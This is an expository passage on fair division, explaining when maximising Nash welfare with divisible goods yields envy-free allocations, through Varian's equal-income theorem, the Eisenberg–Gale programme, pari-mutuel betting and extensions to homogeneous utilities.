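# Maximising Nash welfare with divisible goods: when the result is envy-free and when it is not

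## Sharing goods, envy and the product of utilities

The Nash rule divides goods among people with equal claims by choosing the division that maximises the product of their utilities. John Nash introduced this product in 1950 as a solution to two-person bargaining, and economists and computer scientists later used it to share out land, common facilities and inheritances. When the goods can be split in any proportion and the value of a share is the sum of the values of its parts, the result is envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share, although the rule does not require this. Envy can arise when extra units of a good are worth less and less, when there are caps on what a person may receive, or when the goods cannot be split.

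### Goods, utilities and allocations

In the basic setting, *n* people own *m* divisible goods in common, such as fuel or machine time. They have equal claims to the goods and make no side payments, though a sum of money may be one of the goods. An *allocation* specifies what fraction of each good each person receives. The fractions of any one good add up to at most one, and everything a person receives makes up their bundle, or share.

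Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a tank of fuel and a day of machine time. Ann values the whole tank at 8 and the whole day at 2. Bob values the tank at 4 and the day at 6.

These numbers are *utilities*: a person's utility is higher for one bundle than for another when they prefer it. A *linear* utility multiplies the value of each whole good by the fraction received and adds up the results. If person *i* values good *g* at $v_{ig}$ and receives the fraction $x_{ig}$ of it, then

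$$u_i = \sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{ig}.$$

Half the tank and the whole day are therefore worth 4 + 2 = 6 to Ann. This is a strong assumption because it means that the second half of the tank is worth exactly as much as the first, and that fuel is worth no more to someone who also has a machine to burn it in. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, defend additive values as practical, since people can state them by dividing a fixed number of points among the goods, while more complex preferences are often hard to elicit.

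An allocation is *efficient* if no other feasible allocation makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Splitting both goods equally gives Ann and Bob 5 each, while giving Ann the tank and Bob the day gives them 8 and 6, so the equal split is not efficient. Efficiency has little to do with fairness. Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that giving everything to one person is efficient whenever that person always wants more.

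An allocation is *proportional* if each of the *n* people receives at least 1/*n* of the value they place on all the goods. Ann and Bob each value all the goods at 10, so each must get at least 5. Ann gets 8 and Bob gets 6, so their allocation is proportional. An allocation is *envy-free* if nobody values another person's share more than their own. Ann values her tank at 8 and Bob's day at 2, and Bob values his day at 6 and Ann's tank at 4, so their allocation is also envy-free.

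### What the no-envy test compares

The test compares Ann's 8 with Ann's 2, never with Bob's 6. It is far from clear what a comparison between two people's utilities would mean. Endriss gives the example that we can reasonably say someone likes chocolate more than strawberries, but perhaps not that they like chocolate more than another person likes pumpkin pie. The no-envy test requires only each person's own ranking of the bundles, not the strength of their preferences. It also does not concern envy as a feeling. In the survey *Fair Allocation Rules*, Thomson (2007) keeps the word because the literature uses it, but notes that a more neutral term might be more accurate.

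Avoiding envy is easy if nothing else matters, since we can split every good equally or throw everything away. It is harder to avoid envy without wasting anything.

The idea is older than its usual attribution. According to Heilmann and Wintein's *No envy*, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set it out with graphs and equations in a 1930 article, after asking his supervisor, the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, what fairness was. Ehrenfest's answer, reported second-hand, was roughly that a division is fair if neither of us wants what the other has. Few economists outside the Netherlands saw the article, which was in Dutch. In 1958 George Gamow and Marvin Stern posed a version of the problem in which three people share brandy and each has their own opinion of which glass holds the most. Duncan Foley brought the test into economics in 1967. He asked each person to imagine changing places with every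 other: "If no one is willing ..." (quoted in Velez 2016, *Fairness and externalities*). Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, gave the test its present form, in which people compare bundles, and studied it together with efficiency.

### Envy-freeness is the stronger requirement

If utilities are linear and all the goods are handed out, an envy-free allocation is always proportional. The values that a person places on the *n* bundles add up to the value they place on all the goods. Because the person envies no one, they value their own bundle at least as much as any other, so it is worth at least the average to them, which is 1/*n* of the total.

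For two people the converse also holds, so every proportional division is envy-free. If Ann values her own share at half of the total or more, she values Bob's at half or less and does not envy him. With three people, proportionality does not restrict how the rest is divided between the other two. Ann may value her own share at a third of the total, a second person's at nothing and the third person's at two thirds, and so envy the third person.

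Chèze (2025), in *Between Proportionnality and Envy-Freeness*, places the two requirements on a single scale. A division is *k*-proportional if, in any group of *k* people, each member values their own share at no less than the average share in the group. Setting *k* = *n* gives proportionality, and setting *k* = 2 gives envy-freeness. When there are only two people, *n* is 2 and the requirements coincide. Chèze also gives an example with four people, in which the rows show how each of them values the four shares:

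| | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 | Share 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Person 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Everyone has at least a third, which is more than the quarter that proportionality requires, but three of the four envy the last person. If each share is a single divisible good, the allocation is also efficient. Each good is held by someone who values it as highly as anyone does, so no reallocation can raise the sum of the four utilities, and any gain for one person would mean a loss for another. Efficiency and proportionality together therefore do not rule out envy.

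### From bargaining to Nash welfare

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can both gain by cooperating, rather than the division of a common stock, and wanted to determine how much each should expect to gain. He set both utilities at zero for the case where they fail to agree, and imposed four conditions on the solution. Efficiency requires that no other possible bargain would be better for both. Symmetry requires that if the set of available utility pairs is unchanged when the two people swap places, both get the same utility. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if the solution to a set of possible bargains also lies in a smaller set contained in it, it is the solution to the smaller set too. Finally, the solution must not depend on the units in which either person's utility is measured. Nash listed the other three as numbered assumptions but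 built this one into the set-up, since his utility functions have no natural unit.

The only solution that meets all four conditions is the bargain with the largest product of utilities. Suppose the units are chosen so that this bargain gives each person 1. Then no available bargain gives the two people more than 2 in total. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1), with a small enough chance of the new bargain, would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). So all the available bargains fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where utilities add up to 2. Efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the only possible solution for the square, and independence of irrelevant alternatives then makes it the solution for the original, smaller set.

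Nash's own example is close to fair division. Bill and Jack own nine small objects between them, have no money, and value any collection at the sum of its parts. The solution is for Bill to hand over his book, whip, ball and bat in return for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. These are gains over what each of them already owned. When people hold a stock in common and nobody has a prior share, the natural starting point is an empty bundle, and the product of gains becomes the product of utilities:

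$$u_1 \times u_2 \times \dots \times u_n.$$

The product of everyone's utilities is called *Nash welfare*. Some writers use the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product) instead, which ranks allocations in the same order. The *Nash rule* selects an allocation that maximises Nash welfare. For Ann and Bob, it gives the tank to Ann and the day to Bob, with a product of 48, compared with 25 for the equal split. Moving a tenth of the tank to Bob would reduce the product to 7.2 × 6.4, or about 46.

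In the theory of social welfare, the product of utilities lies between two better-known objectives, the sum of utilities and the utility of the worst-off person. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* (2002) treats these as the three most important ways to rank lists of utilities, with ties for the worst-off person broken by comparing the next worst-off, and so on. Endriss illustrates the problem with the sum by noting that it ranks utilities of 101 and 0 above 50 and 50. The product reverses this ranking because 101 times 0 is 0.

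Moulin compares all three using the example of a room where people share one radio with five stations and each person likes only one station. Maximising the sum means playing the most popular station all day. Putting the worst-off first means giving each station a fifth of the time, even if one has forty fans and another has one. Maximising the product gives each station time in proportion to its number of fans. Moulin finds this an appealing compromise for choosing music, but not in every case. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can reach only one, he thinks the rescuer should choose the boat with the most people.

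### Changing the units

A further advantage of the product over the other two objectives is that multiplying any person's values by a positive factor does not change which allocation maximises it. Suppose Bob restates his values as 40 for the tank and 60 for the day. His preferences are the same, but the product is now ten times larger for every allocation, so the same allocation still has the largest product. Moulin reports that no other way of scoring a list of utilities has this property.

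| Objective | Bob's values are 4 and 6 | Bob's values are 40 and 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest product | Ann gets the tank, Bob the day | The same |
| Largest sum | Ann gets the tank, Bob the day | Bob gets everything |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | Ann gets 5/6 of the tank, Bob gets the rest | Ann gets the tank and 84% of the day, Bob gets 16% of the day |

In the right-hand column, Ann envies Bob under the sum objective, and Bob envies Ann under the worst-off objective. Whether a given allocation is envy-free depends only on how each person ranks the bundles, so restating Bob's values cannot change it. Restating them can change which allocation these two objectives select, so neither objective guarantees an envy-free result for whatever numbers people write down.

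### Why the absence of envy needs explaining

A rule can be unaffected by the units in which utility is measured and still produce envy. One such rule expresses each person's utility as a percentage of what the whole stock is worth to them, then raises the lowest percentage as far as possible. For example, four people share the tank of fuel and the day of machine time. Two of them can use only fuel, the third can use only machine time, and the fourth values the full tank and the full day equally. The rule brings everyone to 40%, which requires giving the fourth person a fifth of the fuel and three fifths of the machine time. The third person gets the other two fifths of the machine time and envies the fourth.

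Under the Nash rule, the two fuel users split the tank equally, and the other two can split the day equally. The percentages are 50, 50, 50 and 25. These look less equal than before, and the generalist does worse. But the generalist has no reason to swap with anyone, because they value half the tank and half the day the same. The other three have no reason to swap either.

This is odd, because Nash welfare is computed only from each person's utility for their own share, while the no-envy test also depends on what Ann would think of Bob's share. Moulin places the test outside this approach to welfare because it compares what people receive, whereas the approach depends only on how well off they end up. The explanation is that, with linear utilities, the allocation with the largest product is also one that people would reach if they bought the goods at the same prices with equal budgets.

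## Equal incomes leave no envy: Varian's theorem

Suppose Ann and Bob each get one token to spend on the tank of fuel and the day of machine time. The tokens buy nothing else, so neither has a reason to save any. Let the tank and the day cost one token each. Ann gets 8 from the tank and 2 from the day, so she buys the tank. Bob gets 4 from the tank and 6 from the day, so he buys the day. Both goods sell out, and both people get what they wanted at those prices.

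At other prices, supply and demand do not match. If the tank costs 1.2 tokens and the day of machine time costs 0.8, Ann can afford only five sixths of the tank, and Bob wants a day and a quarter of machine time when only one day is available.

An *equal-income equilibrium* is a set of prices and an allocation that fit together in this way. Write $p_g$ for the price of the whole of good *g*, and give everyone a budget of 1. Each person's bundle must cost no more than 1, and they must value it at least as highly as any other bundle they could afford:

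$$u_i(x_i) \ge u_i(y) \quad \text{for every bundle } y \text{ with } \sum_g p_g\,y_g \le 1.$$

The bundles must also add up to the supply, except that some of a good may remain unsold if its price is zero. In Thomson's version, everyone starts with 1/*n* of every good instead of tokens and trades at market prices. The two versions are equivalent because the starting shares are equal in value whatever the prices are.

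### Why nobody envies anybody

In such an equilibrium, Ann could have bought Bob's bundle, because it cost no more than his budget and she had the same budget and faced the same prices. She chose the best bundle she could afford, so she values her own at least as highly as Bob's. The same argument applies to every pair of people, so the allocation is envy-free.

Varian called an envy-free allocation "equitable", and called it "fair" only if it was also efficient. As Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia note in *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory* (2025), he thought this could only be a minimal requirement, because it depends only on people's preferences and the total amount of goods.

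A market with unequal budgets can leave envy. In an example from Hervés-Beloso and colleagues, one person starts with all of one good, say the tank, and a second person with all of another, the day. The first person's utility is their fraction of the tank times their fraction of the day. The second person's is the same, but with the tank fraction squared. At the prices they trade at, the tank is worth a third more than the day, so the first person has the larger budget. Each ends up with half the tank, but the first gets two thirds of the day and the second only one third, so the second envies the first. With equal budgets, the first would have bought 3/7 of the tank and 3/5 of the day, the second would have bought 4/7 and 2/5, and neither would want to swap.

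### Why nothing goes to waste

Suppose some other division of the same goods made Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than 1, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least 1. If Bob could get something just as good as his old bundle for 0.9, he could have spent the other 0.1 on a little more of everything and done better. The new bundles therefore cost more than *n* in total. But the old bundles cost at most *n* and included all of every good with a positive price, so no division of the same goods can cost more than *n*, and the equilibrium must be efficient.

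A similar calculation shows that the equal-income allocation also passes a stricter test that Varian proposed. No group should be able to take the goods of another group of the same size and divide them so that one of its own members is better off and none is worse off. Ten people's goods cost at most ten tokens, but improving in this way on what ten other people bought would cost more than ten.

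### Envy-free allocations with unequal incomes

Equal incomes are enough to prevent envy, but they are not necessary. Ann could give Bob up to three eighths of the tank without envying him, or keep the whole tank and take up to a sixth of the day without Bob envying her. Every division between these limits is also efficient, because Ann never holds machine time while Bob holds fuel. If Ann has 90% of the tank and Bob has the rest of the goods, the prices that match Bob's preferences are 0.8 for the tank and 1.2 for the day. Neither would swap, even though Ann's share is worth 0.72 at those prices and Bob's is worth 1.28.

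This leeway can disappear in a large and varied population. Thomson describes a later theorem of Varian's, from 1976, about a continuum of people whose tastes differ. If an allocation is envy-free and efficient, and bundles vary smoothly from person to person, it must be an equal-income equilibrium. Everyone has neighbours with almost the same tastes, and would prefer a neighbour's bundle if it were worth slightly more at the market prices, so all incomes must be equal. The result depends on variety as well as numbers, so adding more copies of the same few people does not guarantee it.

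### What each assumption is for

The no-envy step requires only that people have equal budgets, face the same prices, choose the best bundle they can afford, and care only about their own bundle. Their preferences can otherwise take any form.

Efficiency also depends on people always having a use for their remaining budget. Monotone preferences, under which more of every good is better, ensure this. Without them, someone who already had enough of everything might spend their last tokens on fuel they would never burn, even though another person needed it.

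Convexity helps to ensure that an equilibrium exists, though neither argument uses it. Preferences are *convex* if mixing two equally good bundles never gives a worse one. Every concave utility, including every linear one, represents convex preferences. Thomson states the standard result that if preferences are continuous, monotone and convex, an equal-income equilibrium exists, and so does an envy-free and efficient allocation.

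An example shows what can happen otherwise. Two people have identical preferences, and each can use fuel or machine time but not both. A bundle is worth as much as its more valuable part, with the whole tank of fuel worth 4 and the whole day of machine time worth 2. Half the tank and the whole day are therefore worth 2 each, but an even mixture of them, a quarter of the tank and half the day, is worth only 1.

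Since the two people rank all bundles in the same way, an allocation is envy-free only if it gives them equal utility. They cannot both have more than 2, because the day is worth at most 2 and only one of them can have more than half the tank. But giving one of them the tank and the other the day yields 4 and 2, which is better for one and no worse for the other. So every envy-free allocation is inefficient, and no rule can achieve both properties here. The Nash rule gives one person the tank and the other the day, with a utility product of 8, and the person with the day envies the other.

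No prices work. If the tank costs more than twice as much as the day, both people want only machine time, and if it costs less than twice as much, both want only fuel. If it costs exactly twice as much, the prices are 4/3 and 2/3, and one token buys either three quarters of the tank or a day and a half of machine time. Neither person will mix the two, so no combination of their purchases adds up to one tank and one day. With linear utilities of 4 for the tank and 2 for the day, the same prices would work. One person could buy three quarters of the tank, and the other the remaining quarter and the whole day.

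Thomson credits Varian with the finding that envy-free and efficient allocations may not exist without convexity. This can happen even when preferences are smooth and more of either good is always better, not only when people have no use for part of what they hold. Thomson reports a stronger result by Maniquet (1999) for such preferences. With two goods and three people, every efficient allocation can give someone at least as much of both goods as someone else, and more of one.

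Convexity is sufficient for existence but not always necessary. As Kranich explains in *Equity in Production Economies with Dedicated Factors* (2017), Varian showed that another condition can replace it. An envy-free and efficient allocation also exists if, among the allocations that cannot be improved for everyone at once, no two leave every person exactly as well off under one as under the other. The fuel-or-time example violates this condition, because once the two people halve the tank, they have 2 each however they divide the day.

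### When people differ in ability

So far we have assumed that the goods already exist. If people must work to produce them, leisure becomes part of what each person receives, and one person cannot use another's leisure. Pazner and Schmeidler showed in 1974 that there may then be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free, even when preferences and production are linear.

Biswas, in *Distributive Justice and Allocation by the Market*, discusses the problem using an example of two people, Robert and Mary, who own nothing but their time. Robert is more productive. Suppose a day of his work produces 10 units of food and a day of hers produces 1. He values a day off as much as 3 units of food, and she values a day off as much as 2 units.

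Efficiency requires Robert to work all day, since his work produces more than his leisure is worth to him. Mary should take the day off. (The only efficient allocations in which she works leave her with no food, and then she envies Robert.) Robert will envy Mary unless he gets at least 3 more units of food than she does, but Mary will envy Robert if he gets more than 2 extra units, so any division of the 10 units leaves at least one of them envious.

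Robert and Mary can even envy each other. If Robert has 6.25 units and Mary 3.75, each would rather be in the other's place, but if they swapped, Mary would be at work and Robert at home, and there would be only 1 unit of food. This cannot happen at an efficient allocation of goods that already exist, because two people who envied each other could both gain by swapping. Nor can there be a circle of people who each envy the next, since they could all gain by passing their bundles round. So at least one person envies nobody, and there is at least one person whom nobody envies, a result Thomson attributes to Varian and to Feldman and Kirman, all in 1974.

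The conflict in production depends on who values leisure more. If Robert valued a day off at 2 and Mary at 3, a difference of 2.5 units would satisfy both. Thomson reports that Piketty (1994) showed more generally that when a single good is produced linearly from labour, envy-free and efficient allocations exist if less productive people always require more compensation for giving up leisure than more productive people do. Varian had already shown that such allocations exist if everyone has the same abilities or the same preferences. But according to Hervés-Beloso and colleagues, Pazner and Schmeidler conjectured that whenever two people's labour has different prices in every efficient production plan, there are preferences for which no such allocation exists.

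Varian responded by changing the comparison, so that Mary's envy counts only if she would want Robert's food after doing as much work as *she* would need to produce what he produces. If both keep what they produce, Robert has 10 units and Mary takes the day off and has none. She would need ten days to match his output, so she has no complaint under this test. In general, dividing any existing goods equally and letting people control their own time leads to an allocation that passes.

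But this definition lets able people keep all the benefits of their ability, including ability they were born with. Biswas objects that it may require too much of the less able. If Mary refuses to work the twenty-two hours a day she would need to match Robert, that hardly means she deserves to be poor. Biswas adds that Varian admitted the definition was conservative.

Varian also considered dividing everything equally, including the value of people's time. Robert's day is worth 10 and Mary's 1, so each has 5.5 to spend. A day off would cost Robert 10, so he works and eats 5.5 units, while Mary pays 1 for her day off and eats 4.5. Robert now envies Mary, whose food and leisure would be worth 7.5 to him. Their incomes are equal, but Robert faces a higher price for leisure, so he could not have bought what Mary has.

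The equal-budget argument still works for production from raw materials that nobody consumes directly. Kranich shows that if people own equal shares of these materials and of any profits, the market outcome is efficient and envy-free. He nevertheless rejects the absence of envy as a test of fairness here. Suppose all the materials go into a product that only one of two people wants, and that person gets all of it. The outcome is efficient, and the other person envies nobody despite getting nothing. But the materials could have made something that the other person wanted.

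### Varian's theorem and the product of utilities

None of these arguments involves multiplying utilities, so the theorem alone does not prove that the Nash rule is envy-free. The results that Thomson attributes to Varian's 1974 paper concern equilibria, envy and efficiency, not the allocation with the largest product of utilities. This is not decisive, because his survey covers only rules based on how people rank bundles, and the product also depends on how utility is measured. But *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017), which studies indivisible goods and does discuss the Nash rule, also credits Varian only with showing that an envy-free and efficient allocation exists when goods are divisible. The equal-budget argument is not Varian's alone, since Kranich traces it to Foley in 1967 and to Kolm and to Schmeidler and Vind in 1972.

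Applying Varian's theorem to the Nash rule also requires showing that the allocation with the largest product of utilities is an equal-income equilibrium. For linear utilities, this follows from a theorem of Eisenberg and Gale.

With more general preferences, there may be several equal-income equilibria that give people different utilities. Biswas mentions one possible cause, Giffen goods, which people buy more of when the price rises. By Varian's theorem, all of these equilibria are envy-free, but Ann may prefer one and Bob another, and the theorem gives no reason to choose either. The Nash rule selects an allocation with the largest product of utilities, but for some preferences that allocation is not an equilibrium.

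## Why the Nash rule reaches an equal-income equilibrium

Until now Ann and Bob have wanted different things, so she could take the tank and he could take the day of machine time. Now suppose both care mainly about fuel. Ann values the tank at 9 and the day at 1, while Bob values them at 7.5 and 2.5.

The Nash rule gives Bob the whole day and splits the tank. If Ann has the fraction *t* of the tank, the product of utilities is 9*t* × (10 − 7.5*t*), which is largest when *t* is two thirds. Ann's share is then worth 6 to her. Bob's third of the tank and his day are worth 2.5 each to him, or 5 in total. Ann values Bob's share at 3 + 1 = 4, so she does not envy him. Bob values Ann's share at two thirds of 7.5, or 5, the same as his own, so he does not envy her either.

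Maximising the sum of utilities would instead give Ann the whole tank and Bob only the day. Ann's utility would be 9 and Bob's 2.5, and Bob would value Ann's share at 7.5, three times as much as his own.

There are two ways to prove that the Nash rule always gives an envy-free allocation when utilities are linear. One is to find prices at which the Nash allocation is an equal-income equilibrium and then apply the equal-budget argument. The other does not use prices.

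### The Eisenberg–Gale programme

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and leaves the ranking of allocations unchanged. The Nash rule therefore solves

$$\max \sum_i \log u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ig} \le 1 \ \text{ for every good } g, \qquad x_{ig} \ge 0,$$

where $u_i = \sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{ig}$ as before. Economists call this the Eisenberg–Gale programme, after Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale, who published a version of it in 1959. We assume that everyone values at least one good, so the largest product is above zero.

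A little more of good *g* raises $\log u_i$ at the rate $v_{ig}/u_i$, which is the extra value as a proportion of what person *i* already has. Anyone who holds some of a good at the best allocation must have the highest rate for it, because otherwise moving a little of it to someone with a higher rate would increase the sum. If we write $p_g$ for the highest rate, then

$$\frac{v_{ig}}{u_i} \le p_g \quad \text{for every person } i, \text{ with equality if } x_{ig} > 0.$$

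Also, any good with a positive $p_g$ must be fully allocated. These conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. The objective is concave and the supply limits are linear, so an allocation that no small change can improve is optimal.

In the example, the rates for the tank are 9/6 for Ann and 7.5/5 for Bob. Both are 1.5, because two people who share a good must have the same rate for it. Ann's rate for the day is 1/6, which is lower than Bob's 2.5/5, so she gets none of it.

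The numbers $p_g$ are the Lagrange multipliers on the supply limits. Each measures how fast the objective would grow with the supply of good $g$. With 1% more fuel, the largest product would rise by about 1.5%, and with 1% more machine time, by about 0.5%. Economists call such multipliers *shadow prices*, and here they also serve as the prices in the equal-income equilibrium.

### Everyone spends exactly one token

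Suppose Ann and Bob have to buy the goods at the shadow prices, so that the tank costs 1.5 tokens and the day costs 0.5. The ratio $v_{ig}/p_g$ is then the value that person *i* gets per token spent on good *g*. (A good has a shadow price of zero only if nobody values it, so we can ignore such goods.) Rearranging the condition above shows that this ratio is at most $u_i$ for every good and equals $u_i$ for the goods that person *i* holds, so people hold only the goods that give them the best value per token.

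For each good that person *i* holds, the price is $v_{ig}/u_i$. Multiplying by the fraction held and adding up over goods gives the cost of the whole bundle:

$$\sum_g p_g\,x_{ig} = \frac{\sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{ig}}{u_i} = \frac{u_i}{u_i} = 1.$$

Everyone's bundle costs exactly one token at the shadow prices, although the programme has no budget constraints. One token buys person $i$ a utility of at most $u_i$, which their bundle already gives them, so nobody could have spent their token better. These prices and the Nash allocation therefore form an equal-income equilibrium, and by the equal-budget argument nobody envies anybody.

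| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Value per token spent on the tank | 6 | 5 |
| Value per token spent on the day | 2 | 5 |
| Tokens spent on the tank | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tokens spent on the day | 0 | 0.5 |

The table also shows why Bob is indifferent between the two shares. Ann spent her token on fuel, which gives Bob 5 per token, the same as his own purchases. Ann prefers her own share because half of Bob's token went on machine time, which gives her only 2 per token instead of 6.

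The Nash rule prevents envy, but ties like Bob's are common. They occur whenever someone holds some of every good in another person's bundle. Mehta (2020), in *Fair Division through Competitive Equilibrium*, gives an example in which one person values two goods at 2 and 1 and another values them at 3 and 1. The first person gets a quarter of the more valuable good and all of the other, and values this share at 1.5, the same as the other person's share.

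### Where the programme came from

Eisenberg and Gale were studying bets on horses. *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities* (Brown and Lin, 2012) describes their model, in which each bettor has a fixed budget and an opinion about each horse's chance of winning. All the stakes go into one pot, and those who backed the winner divide it in proportion to their stakes. Bettors want the highest expected winnings, but these depend on the odds, which depend on everyone's bets. The problem is to find bets that nobody would want to change at the odds they produce.

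Pooled betting on a horse race is the same problem as dividing fuel and machine time. The goods are claims to the pot, one for each horse. A bettor who put up a third of the money staked on a horse owns a third of its claim, which pays out if that horse wins. A bettor's expected winnings are the sum, over horses, of the probability that the horse wins times the fraction of its claim the bettor owns, so utility is linear. The price of a claim is the total amount staked on the horse. In equilibrium, each bettor backs only the horses with the highest ratio of believed probability to price.

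Eisenberg and Gale proved that equilibrium prices exist and are unique. If the budgets add up to 1, so do the prices, and they can serve as the group's joint estimate of each horse's chances. Patz and Picur (1975), in *Obtaining Consensus Probability Distributions and the Pari-Mutual Method*, work through a case with three bettors who have equal budgets:

| | Horse 1 | Horse 2 | Horse 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
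| Bettor 1's estimate | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Bettor 2's estimate | 75% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Bettor 3's estimate | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Average estimate | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Equilibrium price | 50% | 33% | 17% |

Bettor 1 thinks horses 1 and 2 are equally likely to win, but stakes everything on horse 2 because less money is on it. Bettor 2 stakes everything on horse 1, and bettor 3 splits their stake equally between horses 1 and 3. None of them would swap betting slips with another. For example, bettor 1 expects half the pot from their own slip, a third from bettor 2's and a sixth from bettor 3's.

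Here the prices understate the favourite's chances and overstate the outsider's, relative to the average estimates. Brown and Lin find the same pattern in several other cases and suggest that it may partly explain why favourites are better bets than outsiders at real racetracks. They also show that nobody needs to solve the programme. If bettors with randomly drawn opinions arrive one at a time, and each puts a dollar on the horse that looks best at the current odds, the share of the money on each horse converges to its equilibrium price with probability one.

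Eisenberg and Gale allowed budgets to differ. Person *i*'s term in the sum is then $b_i \log u_i$, where $b_i$ is their budget, and the same calculation shows that they spend exactly $b_i$. Mehta gives a guarantee for this case. If a person divides the value they place on each bundle by its owner's budget, their own bundle scores at least as high as anyone else's. If Ann had two tokens and Bob had one, she would get eight ninths of the tank. Bob would value her share at 6.67 and his own at 3.33, so he would envy her, but he would value her share at no more than twice his own, which is the ratio of their budgets.

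### The proof without prices

The absence of envy also follows directly from the fact that no small transfer can increase the product. Suppose that person *k* holds some of good *g*, and move a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the good from *k* to *i*. Everyone else's utility stays the same, so the product of these two utilities cannot rise:

$$(u_i + \varepsilon v_{ig})(u_k - \varepsilon v_{kg}) \le u_i u_k.$$

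Multiply out, divide by $\varepsilon$ and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. What remains is $v_{ig}u_k \le v_{kg}u_i$, or

$$\frac{v_{ig}}{u_i} \le \frac{v_{kg}}{u_k}.$$

This holds for every good in *k*'s bundle. Now multiply both sides by $x_{kg}$, the amount that *k* holds, and add up over all goods. Goods that *k* does not hold contribute nothing to either side. The result is

$$\frac{\sum_g v_{ig}\,x_{kg}}{u_i} \le \frac{\sum_g v_{kg}\,x_{kg}}{u_k} = \frac{u_k}{u_k} = 1.$$

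The numerator on the left is what *i* would get from *k*'s bundle. It is at most $u_i$, so *i* does not envy *k*.

Ann does not envy Bob. His share is a third of the tank and all of the day, and her rates for these goods are 1.5 and 1/6, so his share comes to 0.5 + 1/6 = 2/3 at her rates. This is the ratio of the 4 she would get from his share to the 6 she gets from her own. Ann's share is the other two thirds of the tank, for which Bob's rate is also 1.5, so it comes to exactly 1 at his rates. He therefore values it the same as his own share and does not envy her.

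The same steps fail for the sum of utilities. When the sum is as large as possible, the transfer condition is $v_{ig} \le v_{kg}$, and adding up over *k*'s bundle shows only that *i* values the bundle no more than *k* does. Bob values the tank at 7.5, less than Ann's 9, but he still prefers it to his own bundle, which he values at 2.5. Under the Nash rule, we divide each person's values by that person's own utility, so the bound is 1 for everyone, which means that *i* values *k*'s bundle no more than *i*'s own.

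The Nash rule can pass the envy-freeness test, which compares each person's share with other people's, even though it uses only people's utilities for their own shares. This is because Ann's values for the goods in Bob's share determine both how much utility his share would give her and how much her utility would rise if some of those goods moved to her. When the product of utilities is at its largest, no such move can increase the product.

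### Utilities that scale with the bundle

Both proofs extend beyond linear utilities to any that are continuous, non-negative, concave and homogeneous of degree one. The last condition means that multiplying a bundle by any factor multiplies its value by the same factor. These utilities can allow for goods that people want to use together.

Suppose first that these utilities have derivatives, and write $\partial_g u_i(x_i)$ for the value to person *i* of a little more of good *g*, given the bundle they have. This takes the place of $v_{ig}$ in the transfer condition. Multiplying by *k*'s holdings and adding up as before gives

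$$\frac{\sum_g x_{kg}\,\partial_g u_i(x_i)}{u_i(x_i)} \le \frac{\sum_g x_{kg}\,\partial_g u_k(x_k)}{u_k(x_k)}.$$

The right-hand side is still 1. This is where homogeneity enters, through *Euler's identity*:

$$\sum_g x_g\,\partial_g u(x) = u(x).$$

Differentiating $u(\lambda x) = \lambda u(x)$ with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives $\sum_j x_j \, \partial u(x)/\partial x_j = u(x)$, where $x_j$ is the amount of good $j$ in the bundle. A bundle is therefore worth the sum of its parts when we value each part at its marginal value.

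The left-hand side needs one more step, because *i*'s marginal values might change if *i* really had *k*'s bundle. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

$$u_i(x_k) \le u_i(x_i) + \sum_g (x_{kg} - x_{ig})\,\partial_g u_i(x_i) = \sum_g x_{kg}\,\partial_g u_i(x_i).$$

The inequality follows from concavity, and the equality follows from Euler's identity applied to $u_i$. So $u_i(x_k)$ is at most the numerator on the left-hand side, which is at most $u_i(x_i)$, and *i* does not envy *k*. Concave utilities that are not homogeneous do not satisfy Euler's identity, so *i* may envy *k*.

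Several families of utilities that economists use often meet both conditions:

| Family | Utility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas | $\prod_g x_g^{a_g}$, where the exponents are positive and add up to 1 | People spend the fraction $a_g$ of their budget on good *g*, whatever its price |
| Leontief | $\min_g x_g/a_g$ | People need the goods in fixed proportions |
| CES (constant elasticity of substitution) | $\left(\sum_g v_g\,x_g^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$, where $\rho \le 1$ and $\rho \ne 0$ | A higher $\rho$ makes it easier to replace one good with another, and $\rho = 1$ gives linear utility |

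For Cobb–Douglas utilities, the Nash rule divides each good in proportion to people's exponents for it. In the earlier example from Hervés-Beloso and colleagues, taking the square root of the first person's utility and the cube root of the second's makes both homogeneous of degree one, with tank exponents of 1/2 and 2/3. The Nash rule therefore gives the first person 3/7 of the tank and the second 4/7, the same shares as under equal budgets.

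### Utilities with kinks

Leontief utilities do not always have derivatives. Suppose that Bob's values are still 7.5 and 2.5, but Ann can use fuel only in the machine, which burns a full tank in half a day. Her utility is the fraction of the tank she holds or twice the fraction of the day, whichever is smaller. The Nash rule gives her 4/7 of the tank and 2/7 of the day. Without more machine time, a little more fuel would not raise her utility, but a little less would lower it, so her marginal value for fuel is not a single number.

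We can avoid derivatives by transferring a fraction of a whole bundle instead of a single good. Suppose that *i* envies *k*, so *i* values *k*'s bundle at *r* > 1 times their own. If we give *i* a fraction $\varepsilon$ of everything *k* has, then by homogeneity *k* keeps exactly $1 - \varepsilon$ of their utility.

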